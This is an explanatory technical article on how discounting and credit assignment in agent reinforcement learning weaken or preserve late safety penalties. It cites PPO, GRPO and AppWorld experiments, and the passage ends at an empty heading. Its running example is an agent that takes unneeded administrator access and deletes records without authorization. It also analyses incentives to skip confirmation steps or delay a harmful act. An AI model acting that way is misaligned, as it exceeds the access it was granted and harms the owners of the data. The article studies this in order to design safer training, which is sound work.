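# Late-Episode Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning for Agents: Discounting, Credit Assignment and Weighting

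## How agents are trained by reinforcement learning, and what a late safety penalty is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns from the consequences of its actions. The agent attempts a task, a scoring rule turns what happened into numbers called rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more common. Developers of language models first used the method at scale to fit single answers to human preferences. They now also use it to train agents that browse the web, call tools and write code over many steps.

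A safety penalty is a negative reward for an act that the developers want the agent to avoid, such as deleting data without permission. A late penalty follows an unsafe act near the end of a long attempt. By then the agent has made many other choices, some of which may have made the act possible. The training algorithm has to use this single penalty to adjust the right choices. Some standard parts of these algorithms shrink the penalty or spread it out, and others leave it unchanged.

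An episode is one attempt at a task, from the first instruction to the end; many papers call it a trajectory. A turn is one action by the agent (its text and any tool call) plus the environment's reply. A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a language model writes. The policy is the model, seen as a rule that gives each possible next action a probability in the current state. For a language model, the state is roughly everything in its context.

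### The running example

An agent has 100 turns, numbered 0 to 99, and writes 200 tokens in each, for a total of 20,000. It makes the enabling decision at turn 20, when it takes broader access than the task needs, such as an administrator's credential where a read-only one would do. At turn 90 it uses that access to delete records without authorization and receives a penalty of 1. At turn 99 it completes the task and receives a reward of 1. The reward at every other turn is 0.

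These numbers are small by current standards, so the example is a mild case of any effect that grows with the token count. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training methods assign credit, reports that agent episodes run from 10 to more than 100 turns and routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. One software-engineering set-up in the survey averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. The accident is also plausible. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that wiped a finished season from a production server, although in that case someone had given the agent its access.

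In the example, the penalty arrives on the same turn as the deletion, turn 90, but 70 turns after the decision that enabled it, at turn 20. An algorithm can therefore discourage one strongly and the other weakly, so the two effects need to be considered separately.

### Return, critic and advantage

The quantity that training tries to raise is the return, the sum of rewards from a given step onward. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, writes it as

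Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward that follows the action at step t, and the discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Language models are usually trained with γ = 1, which means no discounting. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, found this setting in nearly all training frameworks. Lambert explains that the reward scores a whole answer, so there is no principled reason to give its earlier tokens less weight. He adds that discounting may become relevant again for agents, whose steps are separate decisions with separate consequences.

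In the running example with γ = 1, the returns from turn 20 and turn 90 are both −1 + 1 = 0. An episode in which the agent deletes nothing and fails the task also returns 0. With a penalty of 1, training therefore favors neither success with a deletion nor harmless failure, even without discounting for delay.

A raw return is a poor guide to whether a particular action was good, because it also reflects how promising the situation already was. Many algorithms therefore train a critic, or value function V(s), which estimates the return to expect from state s. The advantage of an action is the difference between the return to expect after that action and the return to expect in the state generally: A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q is the expected return once the agent has chosen a. The policy-gradient update then changes the model's parameters θ in proportion to

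Aₜ ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ).

The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more probable. The update moves the parameters in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative, and the size of the advantage scales the step.

An example with invented probabilities illustrates how this affects the two questions. Suppose γ is 1 and the agent always completes the task. It takes the broad access in 40% of episodes and, once it has that access, deletes the records half the time. Just before turn 90, an agent with broad access has an expected return of 0.5. Deleting the records gives a return of 0, so the deletion has an advantage of −0.5. At turn 20, the expected return is 0.5 for the broad access and 1 for the narrow access. The average over the policy's choices is 0.8, so the broad access has an advantage of −0.3.

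Now suppose training has cut the deletion rate among agents with access from one half to one in a hundred. The advantage of deleting grows in magnitude to −0.99, while the advantage of taking the broad access shrinks to −0.006 because the access now almost never leads to harm. Even with a perfect critic and no discounting, an agent can therefore learn to leave the records alone but keep collecting access it does not need. A penalty on the access itself would keep discouraging it at turn 20, however rarely deletion follows.

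Real algorithms can only estimate advantages from the episodes they have sampled, so an update does not directly change the probability of an action that appears in none of them. How a late penalty affects training depends largely on this estimation, which the two most common algorithms do differently.

### PPO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the standard method that uses a critic. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a loop that runs the current policy, estimates an advantage for each action, takes several gradient steps on that batch, then discards the batch and collects a new one. To keep the repeated steps from changing the policy too much, PPO tracks the ratio ρ between an action's probability under the new policy and under the policy that collected the data, and maximizes the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)A),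 where A is the advantage. For an action with a negative advantage and ε = 0.2, this term stops changing once the action has become 20% less probable, however large the penalty is. Clipping has no effect on the first gradient step, where ρ is 1, and Lambert says one to four steps per batch is common. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalized score, based only on task reward, of 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping.

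Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the critic, which for a language model is usually a second large network that needs its own memory and is hard to train well. Instead, it samples a group of episodes for the same task. The advantage of each episode is its total reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the episode receives that same advantage. In the running example, the turn-20 decision, the deletion and the 98 other turns all receive the same advantage. Delay does not shrink the penalty, because the calculation does not depend on when a reward arrived.

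*TRACE* (2026) notes that an outcome reward can rank a good episode above a bad one but cannot tell useful tool calls from harmful ones within the same episode. Zhang says credit from an outcome reward becomes increasingly uninformative as episodes lengthen. He estimates that, under a success-or-failure reward, going from one turn to 100 makes the learning signal for each action about a hundred times weaker relative to the noise. This estimate comes from a scaling argument about gradient variance, so it is best read as an order of magnitude.

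Comparing episodes provides part of the credit assignment that is missing within a single episode. For example, eight episodes might all complete the task, with four taking broad access and one of those four deleting the records. The returns are one 0 and seven 1s, with a mean of 0.875. Without division by the standard deviation, the deleting episode gets an advantage of −0.875 and each of the others gets +0.125. The advantages sum to −0.5 for the four choices of broad access and +0.5 for the four choices of narrow access, so training somewhat discourages the choice that made the deletion possible. For a harmless action that all eight episodes share, the advantages sum to zero. The blame that GRPO assigns to harmless turns is therefore mostly noise that averages out over enough episodes, though this may take a great many episodes when violations are rare.

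Some evidence suggests that uniform credit hurts in practice. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) compared GRPO, PPO and two simpler policy-gradient methods on eight tasks in *GEM*, a collection of text environments for training agents. GRPO did reasonably well on the single-turn tasks but fell short in the number-guessing and Sudoku games, which give rewards at every turn. The comparison measured task return and did not include a safety penalty.

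### What counts as one action

"One step of delay" has no fixed meaning for a language-model agent, because a researcher can cut an episode into actions in more than one way. Liu and colleagues distinguish three:

- Each token is an action. Episodes then last thousands of steps, and it is hard to say what reward a single token deserves. Successful uses of this view tend to give one reward at the end and set γ = 1.
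- Each complete response is an action, so that one step is one turn. Rewards can arrive at any turn and γ can take any value.
- The whole interaction is a single action. This is how most multi-turn work applies GRPO. It fixes γ at 1 in effect and leaves room for only one reward per episode.

For the distance between turn 20 and turn 90, the choice makes an enormous difference:

| One action is | Steps from enabling decision to penalty | Weight of the penalty at turn 20 if γ = 0.99 |
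|---|---|---|
| a token | 14,000 | less than 10⁻⁶¹ |
| a turn | 70 | 0.49 |
| the whole episode | 0 | 1 (γ has no effect) |

A discount of 0.99 per turn halves the penalty by the time it reaches the enabling decision, but the same discount per token reduces it to almost zero. A token-level discount would have to be about 0.99995 to halve the penalty. A reported value of γ is therefore little help for judging its effect on late penalties unless the reader knows whether it applies per turn or per token.

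Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that, at γ = 1, the token and turn descriptions assign every episode the same return. The unit can still matter for a critic-based method, because the usual advantage estimator has its own decay. Ren and colleagues apply that decay once per turn instead of once per token, partly because of what they found in 2,048 episodes from one search agent's training run. Differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variation in the critic's values within an episode, so the critic's estimates changed mostly when the environment replied and fairly little while the agent was writing. This is one agent on one kind of task, and the values concern task success, but the result supports using the turn as the natural unit for an example like the one here.

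### Penalties, costs and the route to the policy

Developers can express the wrongness of the deletion in the reward or keep it apart:

- A reward penalty is a negative number that they add to the task reward, here −1 at turn 90.
- A cost is a safety signal that they record separately from the reward, usually 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise.
- A cost budget is the greatest expected cost that a constraint allows, for instance one deletion per thousand episodes.

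A large enough task reward can outweigh a penalty for the deletion. A budget instead sets a limit that holds however large the task reward is, at least in theory. A problem with such a budget is called a constrained Markov decision process. A common way to solve it is to apply a penalty with an adjustable weight, the Lagrange multiplier, that rises while the agent exceeds the budget.

Either signal goes through several steps before it changes the policy. First, a rule or monitor has to detect the deletion and assign the penalty to turn 90. If a time limit ends the episode earlier, the deletion never happens, and if the developers discard the finished episode, they discard the penalty too. PPO-style training then often subtracts a KL penalty from the same rewards to discourage the model's token probabilities from moving away from those of a reference model; many GRPO implementations put this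 KL penalty directly into the loss instead. The training code may rescale the rewards. It discounts them into returns and, where there is a critic, combines them with the critic's predictions through generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which mixes short and long look-aheads. It may normalize the resulting advantages over the batch, or over the group in GRPO, and it multiplies them by the probability ratios and clips the result. Finally, it averages over tokens and episodes, where the deletion turn's 200 tokens make up 1% of the 20,000 that the agent wrote, and the optimizer updates the policy.

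## Where the discount factor acts on a late penalty

The discount factor enters the policy gradient in two places, and only one of them separates the enabling decision from the deletion. Both come from the quantity that a discounted algorithm tries to raise, the average discounted reward over the episodes that the policy produces:

J(θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Changing the parameters θ changes this average only by changing the probabilities of the agent's actions. Differentiating gives a product of two sums over each episode, one over its actions and one over its rewards:

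∇J(θ) = E[ (Σₜ ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ)) × (Σᵢ γⁱrᵢ) ]

An action cannot influence a reward that came before it, and the terms that pair an action with an earlier reward average to zero. The action at step t keeps only the rewards from step t onward. Since γⁱ = γᵗ × γⁱ⁻ᵗ, a factor of γᵗ comes out in front, and the rest is the return Gₜ:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Gₜ ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The weight γᵗ is smaller for actions later in the episode. The other weight is inside Gₜ, which multiplies a reward that arrives k steps after the action by γᵏ. Using the advantage in place of Gₜ doesn't change the average.

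Multiplying the two weights gives a penalty at turn 90 the weight γ⁹⁰ for every earlier action. At γ = 0.99 per turn, this is 0.405 for both the deletion and the enabling decision. Che, Vasan and Mahmood (2023) mention in *Correcting discount-factor mismatch in on-policy policy gradient methods* that discounting is equivalent to a task that ends with probability 1 − γ at each step. In such a task, 40.5% of episodes would reach turn 90, so the penalty counts for 40.5% of its undiscounted value.

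Standard implementations do not compute this gradient, because they leave out γᵗ. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular code library, PPO among them. All eight omitted the factor, and only one of the eight papers mentioned the omission. What remains is the look-ahead weight γᵏ, which is 1 for a penalty that arrives on the same turn as the act. In the running example, the weight of the penalty is:

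| | γ = 1 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient, at the deletion (turn 90) | 1 | 0.405 | 0.010 |
| Exact gradient, at the enabling decision (turn 20) | 1 | 0.405 | 0.010 |
| Usual update, at the deletion | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Usual update, at the enabling decision | 1 | 0.495 | 0.028 |

So the usual update discourages the deletion at full strength, whatever the discount factor and however late in the episode the deletion happens. The penalty's effect on the earlier decision that enabled the deletion halves at γ = 0.99 and nearly vanishes at γ = 0.95. With the previous section's invented probabilities, the deletion keeps its advantage of −0.5; a small change in the critic's weighting of other rewards cancels out here. The advantage of taking the broad access shrinks from −0.3 to −0.15 at γ = 0.99 and to −0.008 at γ = 0.95. Discounting further weakens the signal against taking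 broad access, which already fades as deletions become rare.

### Earlier and later rewards

A smaller weight on the penalty matters only relative to the weights on other rewards. The reward for completing the task arrives at turn 99, nine turns after the penalty, so discounting shrinks it even more. Measured from turn 20 at γ = 0.99, the penalty weighs 0.495 and the completion reward 0.452. The return from turn 20 therefore falls from exactly 0 without discounting to −0.043, because discounting makes the deletion count slightly more relative to the success that follows it. When two events are close together, discounting barely changes their ratio, so a late penalty can still outweigh a late reward even when both are small.

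Rewards that come soon after the enabling decision are a different matter. Suppose the broad access saves work and earns an extra 0.6 one turn later, and that it always leads to the deletion 70 turns after the decision. Leaving aside the completion reward, which the agent gets either way, the access is worth:

- 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 at γ = 1;
- 0.594 − 0.495 = +0.099 at γ = 0.99;
- 0.570 − 0.028 = +0.542 at γ = 0.95.

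The same choice is a net loss without discounting but becomes a net gain when the discount factor falls below about 0.9926, where γ⁶⁹ = 0.6. More generally, an early gain g outweighs a penalty c that arrives n turns later whenever g/c is greater than γⁿ. With a gap of 69 turns, the gain has to exceed half the penalty at γ = 0.99, but only 3% of it at γ = 0.95.

Developers could make the penalty larger. Cancelling the gain of 0.6 would take a penalty of 1.2 at γ = 0.99 and almost 21 at γ = 0.95. In the second case, the deletion itself would receive the full penalty of almost 21, undiscounted, and the size needed would still depend on a delay that varies from one episode to the next.

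Restoring γᵗ would not help either, because it multiplies both the gain and the penalty at turn 20 by 0.82. The reversal comes from the discounted objective, and a perfect optimizer would make the same choice. Nota and Thomas give an example in which an agent chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 two steps later. At γ = 0.5 the later reward is worth 0.5, so training drives the probability of choosing the immediate reward to one. A larger γ fixes this case, but Nota and Thomas point out that any γ below 1 causes the same problem over a long enough horizon.

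### What the usual update optimizes

Omitting γᵗ keeps the deletion's own penalty at full strength, but it makes the update a biased estimate of the discounted gradient. *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Thomas, 2014) showed that several published algorithms have this bias, contrary to their authors' claims. Nota and Thomas then proved that, in general, the usual update does not follow the gradient of any other objective either.

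Their counterexample has two consecutive decisions and, with the sign of its reward reversed, is a small version of the running example. The agent takes the broad access with probability p, which depends on a parameter θ₁. If it has the access, it deletes the records on the next turn with probability q, which depends on θ₂, and receives a penalty of 1. The usual update changes θ₁ in proportion to −γp′q and θ₂ in proportion to −pq′, where primes mark derivatives. If these were the partial derivatives of a single function, the derivative of the first with respect to θ₂ would equal the derivative of the second with respect to θ₁. These derivatives are −γp′q′ and −p′q′, which are equal only when γ = 1. For any other γ, the update is not the gradient of a single objective, because it weights the same penalty by γ at the first decision and by 1 at the second.

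This can do harm, though it doesn't always. In another of Nota and Thomas's examples, a single parameter sets the probability of choosing option A at two successive decisions. At the first, A earns 1 and the alternative loses 1. At the second, A loses 2 at once and then earns 100, while the alternative earns 2 and then loses 100. Always choosing A is the better policy. With γ = 0, the usual update counts only the immediate rewards and gives both decisions full weight, so the second decision's push towards the alternative outweighs the first's push towards A. Training approaches a policy that always picks the alternative, for a total of −99, which is the worst possible result with or without discounting. The exact gradient at γ = 0 would ignore the second decision and lead to A. Full weight on late actions is therefore useful only if the return used to update those actions includes their consequences.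 The example requires one parameter to govern both decisions, which is less contrived than it may seem because, as Nota and Thomas note, neural networks routinely share parameters between states.

The paper originally applied the theorem to nearly all modern policy-gradient methods. A corrected version from October 2026 limits it to the average update over whole episodes under the current policy, with exact action values. PPO maximizes an objective on each fixed batch of data, which is consistent with the theorem. At γ = 1, the usual setting for language models, the two updates are identical, so the problem does not arise.

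The size of the loss also depends heavily on γ. In *Revisiting Estimation Bias in Policy Gradients for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Ye and colleagues (2023) analyzed a case in which an agent must act differently in two states that its network represents almost identically. Without γᵗ, training settles on a policy that earns 4γ/(1+γ)² of the best achievable return, which is 89% at γ = 0.5 but more than 99.99% at γ = 0.99. They also found that small learning rates, adaptive optimizers such as Adam, and KL regularization reduce the bias. In their simulated control tasks, the update without γᵗ did much worse than the exact one, and these techniques restored most of its performance.

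### Experiments with and without the missing factor

Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, tested whether the exact gradient, which has the better theory, also works better in practice. They compared ordinary PPO with DisPPO, a version that restores γᵗ, on 12 combinations of a simulated robot and a discount factor. To isolate the effect of γᵗ, they switched off GAE, whose parameter λ adds its own decay, and they averaged each curve over 30 training runs. Ordinary PPO scored higher in 8 of the 12 cases, even though the score was the discounted return that DisPPO is supposed to maximize.

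Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that the network still learns useful features from late steps. At step 300 with γ = 0.99, DisPPO multiplies the update by about 0.05 and learns almost nothing from that step. To test the hypothesis, they built a third version, AuxPPO, with two policy outputs on one shared network. The output that controls the robot learns with weight γᵗ, and a second output, which never acts, learns with weight 1 − γᵗ. Late steps can then improve the shared features while having little direct effect on the robot's behavior. AuxPPO improved on DisPPO in all 8 of those cases and roughly matched ordinary PPO in 5, which supports the hypothesis.

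A second set of environments comes closer to the problem of late penalties. Zhang and colleagues reversed the sign of the reward after the step at which γᵗ falls below 0.05, which is step 299 of at most 1,000 when γ = 0.99. Behavior that earned reward early in the episode then incurred a loss. DisPPO and AuxPPO beat ordinary PPO by a large margin in 10 of 12 cases. The score was again the discounted return, in which everything after the reversal has a weight below 0.05, so this result does not show that γᵗ helps with late harm. Ordinary PPO scored lower because it was trained to reduce late losses that barely affected the score. For a developer who cares about a deletion at turn 90 as much as one at turn 5, that is a point in favor of ordinary PPO. The study measured task return throughout and had no separate measure of safety.

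Che and colleagues also object that γᵗ wastes the samples from late in an episode. They instead average γᵗ over all the times at which the agent visits a state, so a state visited both early and late keeps a reasonable weight. This method matched or exceeded the usual update in task return on several control benchmarks. It would probably help a language-model agent less, because that agent's state includes its whole history and so never recurs exactly. The average over a single visit is just γᵗ, unless the network that estimates the average generalizes across similar states.

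### How the error shrinks as γ approaches 1

Developers who discount often care about the undiscounted total and use γ only to make training easier. Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, therefore treats the usual update as an approximate gradient of the undiscounted objective. The starting point is an identity that writes the undiscounted total in terms of the discounted value function V:

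J = E[V(s₀)] + (1 − γ) Σₜ≥₁ E[V(sₜ)]

A change in the policy affects the right-hand side by changing both the value of each state and how often the agent reaches it. The usual update includes only the first effect. In the two-decision example, the omitted part is −(1 − γ)p′q, the effect of taking broad access on how often the agent can delete the records. The error therefore affects only the decision to take broad access, not the decision to delete.

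Nota proves that the error is at most a constant times 1 − γ. If γ rises toward 1 quickly enough as the learning rate falls, training is again guaranteed to converge to a point where the undiscounted gradient is zero, as in ordinary gradient ascent. The constant can be large, though, and a longer delay before the penalty requires a γ closer to 1 to keep the error small. In the running example, the usual update at turn 20 misses 1 − γ⁷⁰ of the penalty, which is about 70 × (1 − γ) when γ is very close to 1. The shortfall is 50% at γ = 0.99, 7% at 0.999 and 0.7% at 0.9999.

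*Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar result for the discounted objective. It bounds the distance between the state distribution in the exact gradient and the one an algorithm samples from. This bound also shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ, but it grows with episode length. For a task that always ends within 100 turns, the bound at γ = 0.99 is about 2. That is the largest possible distance between two probability distributions on this measure, so the bound guarantees nothing at that setting.

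Wang and colleagues also prove that the usual update reaches the best discounted return when every state has its own parameters and episodes can start in any state. Neither condition holds for a language-model agent. Even where both hold, the best policy for the discounted objective would still take the broad access in the flipped example. In their neural-network experiments on two small grid worlds and a swinging robot arm, training with and without γᵗ became more alike as γ rose. The grid worlds contain hazards, a cliff with a penalty of 5 and holes with a penalty of 10, but they report the discounted return, not how often the agent fell.

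Omitting γᵗ seems to matter little in practice. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) keeps the factor for its proofs but describes the omission as not harmful. The look-ahead weight, which is present with or without γᵗ, affects a late penalty far more.

### Reasons to discount at all

One reason is that discounting reduces variance. The return from an early turn includes the randomness of everything that happens afterward, and discounting shrinks the contribution of distant events. Suppose each of the 80 turns from turn 20 to turn 99 adds independent noise of the same size. Discounting at γ = 0.99 then halves the variance of the return from turn 20, and γ = 0.95 cuts it to about an eighth. This makes the effects of nearby rewards easier to detect, but the late penalty shrinks more than the noise does. At γ = 0.99 the standard deviation of the noise falls to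 71% of its undiscounted level and the penalty falls to 49%. At γ = 0.95 they fall to 36% and 3%. Under this assumption, discounting makes the link between the access and the deletion harder to learn.

Critics are also easier to train with a shorter look-ahead. Zhang and colleagues also ran experiments that kept the full undiscounted return as the score and varied only the critic's discount, from 0.95 to 1. The best discount was always below 1, and setting it to 1 usually lowered performance. Variance did not fully explain this. Giving the critic extra samples from each state should reduce noise, but it significantly lowered performance in 4 of 6 tasks at γ = 1 and generally did not at γ = 0.99. They concluded that an undiscounted critic generalizes less well to states outside its training data. The robots in these tasks collect rewards throughout an episode, so the finding may not apply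 to a critic that must predict one rare penalty.

The third reason applies to tasks with no fixed end. If rewards never exceed R in size, their discounted sum cannot exceed R/(1 − γ), while an undiscounted sum may be infinite. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, give an example of a further difficulty. An agent can stay in a harmless state forever, for a total of 0, or leave it and lose 1. Any policy with even a tiny chance of leaving at each step will leave eventually, so the value jumps from 0 to −1 as soon as that chance is above zero. A gradient method cannot handle this discontinuity.

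Discounting removes the jump by giving little weight to the distant future. If the chance of leaving is one in 10,000 per step and leaving incurs a loss of 1, the value at γ = 0.99 is about −0.01, even though the agent will eventually suffer the loss. For a safety penalty, the undiscounted value of −1 is arguably more accurate. Lee and Ryu show that the jumps occur only at policies that give some action a probability of exactly zero, which a language model's output layer never assigns. For all other policies, they prove a policy-gradient theorem at γ = 1.

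An agent with a turn limit does not need discounting to keep its total reward finite. In *Theoretical Guarantees of Fictitious Discount Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Hu and Zhang call a discount factor in such a task "fictitious" because it is used to reduce variance and is not part of the problem. For language-model agents, the reasons to set γ below 1 are therefore to reduce variance and to make the critic more accurate, and the second reason does not apply to GRPO, which has no critic.

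## Discounting measured in language-model agents

Most language-model training sets γ to 1, so discounting matters mainly in newer methods that give each turn its own credit. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduced one such method, GiGPO, which compares turns that different episodes took from the same state. Its default discount factor is 0.95 per turn. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also discounts the final reward step by step, although its stated objective is the undiscounted reward. Liu and colleagues used a factor of 0.9 for the language games and question-answering tasks in GEM and 1 for everything else.

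These discount factors are low for long episodes. Over the 70 turns of the running example, 0.95 nearly erases the penalty and 0.9 leaves only 0.06% of it. They have also had little testing. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProCredit* that GiGPO adopted 0.95 without comparing it with other values, and they ran the comparison themselves.

### Task completion on AppWorld

AppWorld is a simulated set of everyday applications in which an agent carries out requests through tool calls. Ma and colleagues describe requests such as moving a wake-up alarm earlier and disabling the other alarms. Executable checks then test whether the alarms are in the requested state.

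ProCredit, the training method, runs those checks after every turn. The agent receives half of any change in the fraction of checks passed, plus 1 at the end if the whole task succeeds. Each turn's advantage has two parts. The first compares the whole episode's score with those of the other episodes for the same task, as GRPO does. The second compares the return from that turn onward with the average over all turns in the group. Only the second part contains γ, so the experiment tests discounting in only part of the advantage.

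Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters on 90 tasks, with up to 50 turns per episode and three training runs per setting. The table gives the percentage of the 168 tasks in the normal test set that the agents completed, with the standard deviation over the three runs.

| Method | 4B | 9B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProCredit, γ = 0.95 | 68.5 ± 2.5 | 68.2 ± 5.7 | 65.1 ± 7.4 |
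| ProCredit, γ = 1 | 71.5 ± 0.5 | 78.2 ± 2.6 | 78.7 ± 0.9 |
| GiGPO, γ = 0.95 | 64.5 ± 3.8 | 69.8 ± 2.2 | 57.0 ± 3.3 |
| GiGPO, γ = 1 | 64.7 ± 5.1 | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 74.4 ± 5.2 |
| GRPO | 66.3 ± 1.3 | 72.8 ± 1.0 | 75.0 ± 0.6 |

At 4B, the evidence against discounting is weak. ProCredit's scores with and without discounting differ by about as much as scores vary between runs, and GiGPO's do not differ. At the two larger sizes, both methods did clearly better without discounting. With discounting, they did worse than plain GRPO, and the 35B model completed fewer tasks than the 4B model.

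### The length tax

Ma and colleagues attribute the loss to what they call a length tax. If an episode gains an extra turn that changes nothing, every later reward arrives one turn later and is multiplied by another factor of γ. The return at every turn before the extra one falls by (1 − γ) times the discounted value of those later rewards. At γ = 0.95, each extra turn reduces that value by 5%, whatever the turn was for.

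With a discount factor of 0.95 and a single reward of 1 at the end, the first turn of a successful 20-turn episode has a return of 0.95¹⁹, or 0.38, while the first turn of a successful 30-turn episode has a return of 0.23. The update therefore favors the actions in the shorter episode. When every episode in a group succeeds, their total scores are equal, so the first part of ProCredit's advantage is zero and the only signal comes from the second part, which contains this penalty on length.

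The training data fit this account. Ma and colleagues collected between 119 and 189 groups in which every episode succeeded at each model size. With γ = 0.95, the shortest episode had the highest average credit in 92% to 94% of these groups. When they recomputed the credit for the same episodes with γ = 1, the share fell to between 5% and 16%.

The agents did learn to take fewer turns. Here are the results for the 9B model, with tasks sorted by how often GRPO-trained agents solved them:

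| Task difficulty | Mean turns, γ = 1 | Mean turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| Medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| Hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

Success on the hard tasks fell by half. Ma and colleagues describe the easy tasks as almost unaffected. That is true at 4B (93.3% against 92.6%) but less so here, where success on them fell by more than six points.

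The preference for the shortest success is probably only part of the explanation. In one variant, Ma and colleagues discounted only the all-success groups, and the 9B model completed 73.6% of tasks, about halfway between full discounting and none. In another, they switched off the turn-level part for all-success groups and discounted the rest, and the model completed 68.9%, hardly better than with discounting everywhere. So discounting also lowers completion through the groups that contain failures. The preference for shorter successes applies there too, but γ also weakens the link between an early turn and the progress it makes possible much later, just as it weakens the link between an early turn and a late penalty.

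### Evidence from other tasks

Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, found a loss from discounting in PPO as well. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on small TextWorld text-adventure games with two rooms, three objects and a four-step solution. With all other listed settings equal, the agent won 78% of games at γ = 1 and 66% at γ = 0.99. They report one result per setting, each from 100 test games, so the gap is about two standard errors. Their γ also applies per token. At 0.99 per token, the cumulative discount reaches 0.95 after about five tokens, which is far heavier discounting than any in the AppWorld experiment.

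Liu and colleagues found the opposite in a guessing game. The agent, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, had to find a hidden number between 1 and 50 and learned after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. The best strategy is binary search, which halves the remaining range each time and never needs more than six guesses. Smaller values of γ led to fewer turns and brought the agent close to this strategy. In the games they print, the agent trained with γ = 0.9 opened with 25 and then 12, as binary search requires, while the one trained with γ = 0.999 used up all ten of its trials and repeated a number it had already tried. (Their training method normalizes returns over the batch, which has effects of its own.)

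Ma and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues' work as an argument that discounting is incompatible with group-based training. Liu and colleagues do say that GRPO over whole episodes fixes γ at 1, but they consider this a drawback because it removes the incentive to finish quickly. They note that developers who use GRPO have had to tune a strict turn limit to restore that incentive.

The two results are compatible. In the guessing game, wasted guesses have no value, and the efficient strategy is also the winning one. On AppWorld, harder tasks need more turns, and discounting penalizes necessary turns as much as wasted ones. Yang and colleagues suggest setting γ below 1 as a simple way to control the length of a model's output, which they say researchers have hardly explored, but the AppWorld results show that this can go wrong when the right length varies from task to task.

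A third comparison may not isolate the effect of discounting. In *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, Ding, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems by writing and running code. Averaged over two benchmarks, their method, GTPO, scored 45.4% at γ = 0.5, 45.1% at 0.7, 46.9% at 0.9 and 46.2% at 1, and they conclude that 0.9 is the best balance. However, the scores at γ = 1 are identical to those they report elsewhere for an agent trained without partial credit for wrong answers, whereas the 0.9 agent was trained with it. The two agents may therefore have differed in both discounting and partial credit. When neither agent had partial credit, the discounted one scored slightly lower, at 45.3% against 46.2%. Episodes also had at most three turns, so even at γ = 0.9 the first turn kept at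 least 81% of the final reward.

### Shorter episodes and safety

These four studies recorded task success, returns and numbers of turns. None measured safety or counted violations. Pressure toward short episodes could plausibly make an agent either more or less safe.

Discounting may discourage safe conduct, which often takes extra turns, such as reading a record before changing it, trying a command on a copy, or asking the user to confirm. Under ProCredit's rewards, a turn that only looks something up earns no reward of its own. Its return is the same as the next turn's with γ = 1 and 5% less with γ = 0.95.

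In the running example, suppose that at turn 90 the agent could first spend a turn asking for confirmation, which would remove any risk of an unauthorized deletion. The completion reward would then be ten turns away instead of nine. At γ = 0.95, this lowers its value from 0.630 to 0.599, so with a penalty of 1, asking is worthwhile only if the risk of an unauthorized deletion is above 3.2%. At γ = 0.99 the threshold is 0.9%, and without discounting any risk justifies asking. An agent that optimized the return at γ = 0.95 would therefore skip a check that prevented two deletions in every hundred episodes. A larger penalty helps here because it immediately follows the deletion. A penalty of 10 lowers the threshold at γ = 0.95 to about 0.3%.

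Discounting also gives earlier turns a higher return when extra turns delay a penalty, whereas delaying a positive reward lowers it. At γ = 0.95, each idle turn between taking the broad access and deleting the records reduces the penalty's weight at turn 20 by another 5%. The agent therefore has an incentive to delay the deletion, even though the delay doesn't help the owner of the records.

However, an agent that takes fewer turns has fewer chances to do harm. If every turn carried an independent 0.1% risk of a violation, the drop from 31.2 to 24.1 turns on the hard AppWorld tasks would cut the risk per episode from 3.1% to 2.4%. This assumes that the turns the agent drops are as risky as the ones it keeps. If it mostly drops checks, the risk could rise. Counting how often agents inspect data before they modify it, at each value of γ, would help show whether shorter episodes raise or lower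 the risk.

### Short horizons as a safeguard

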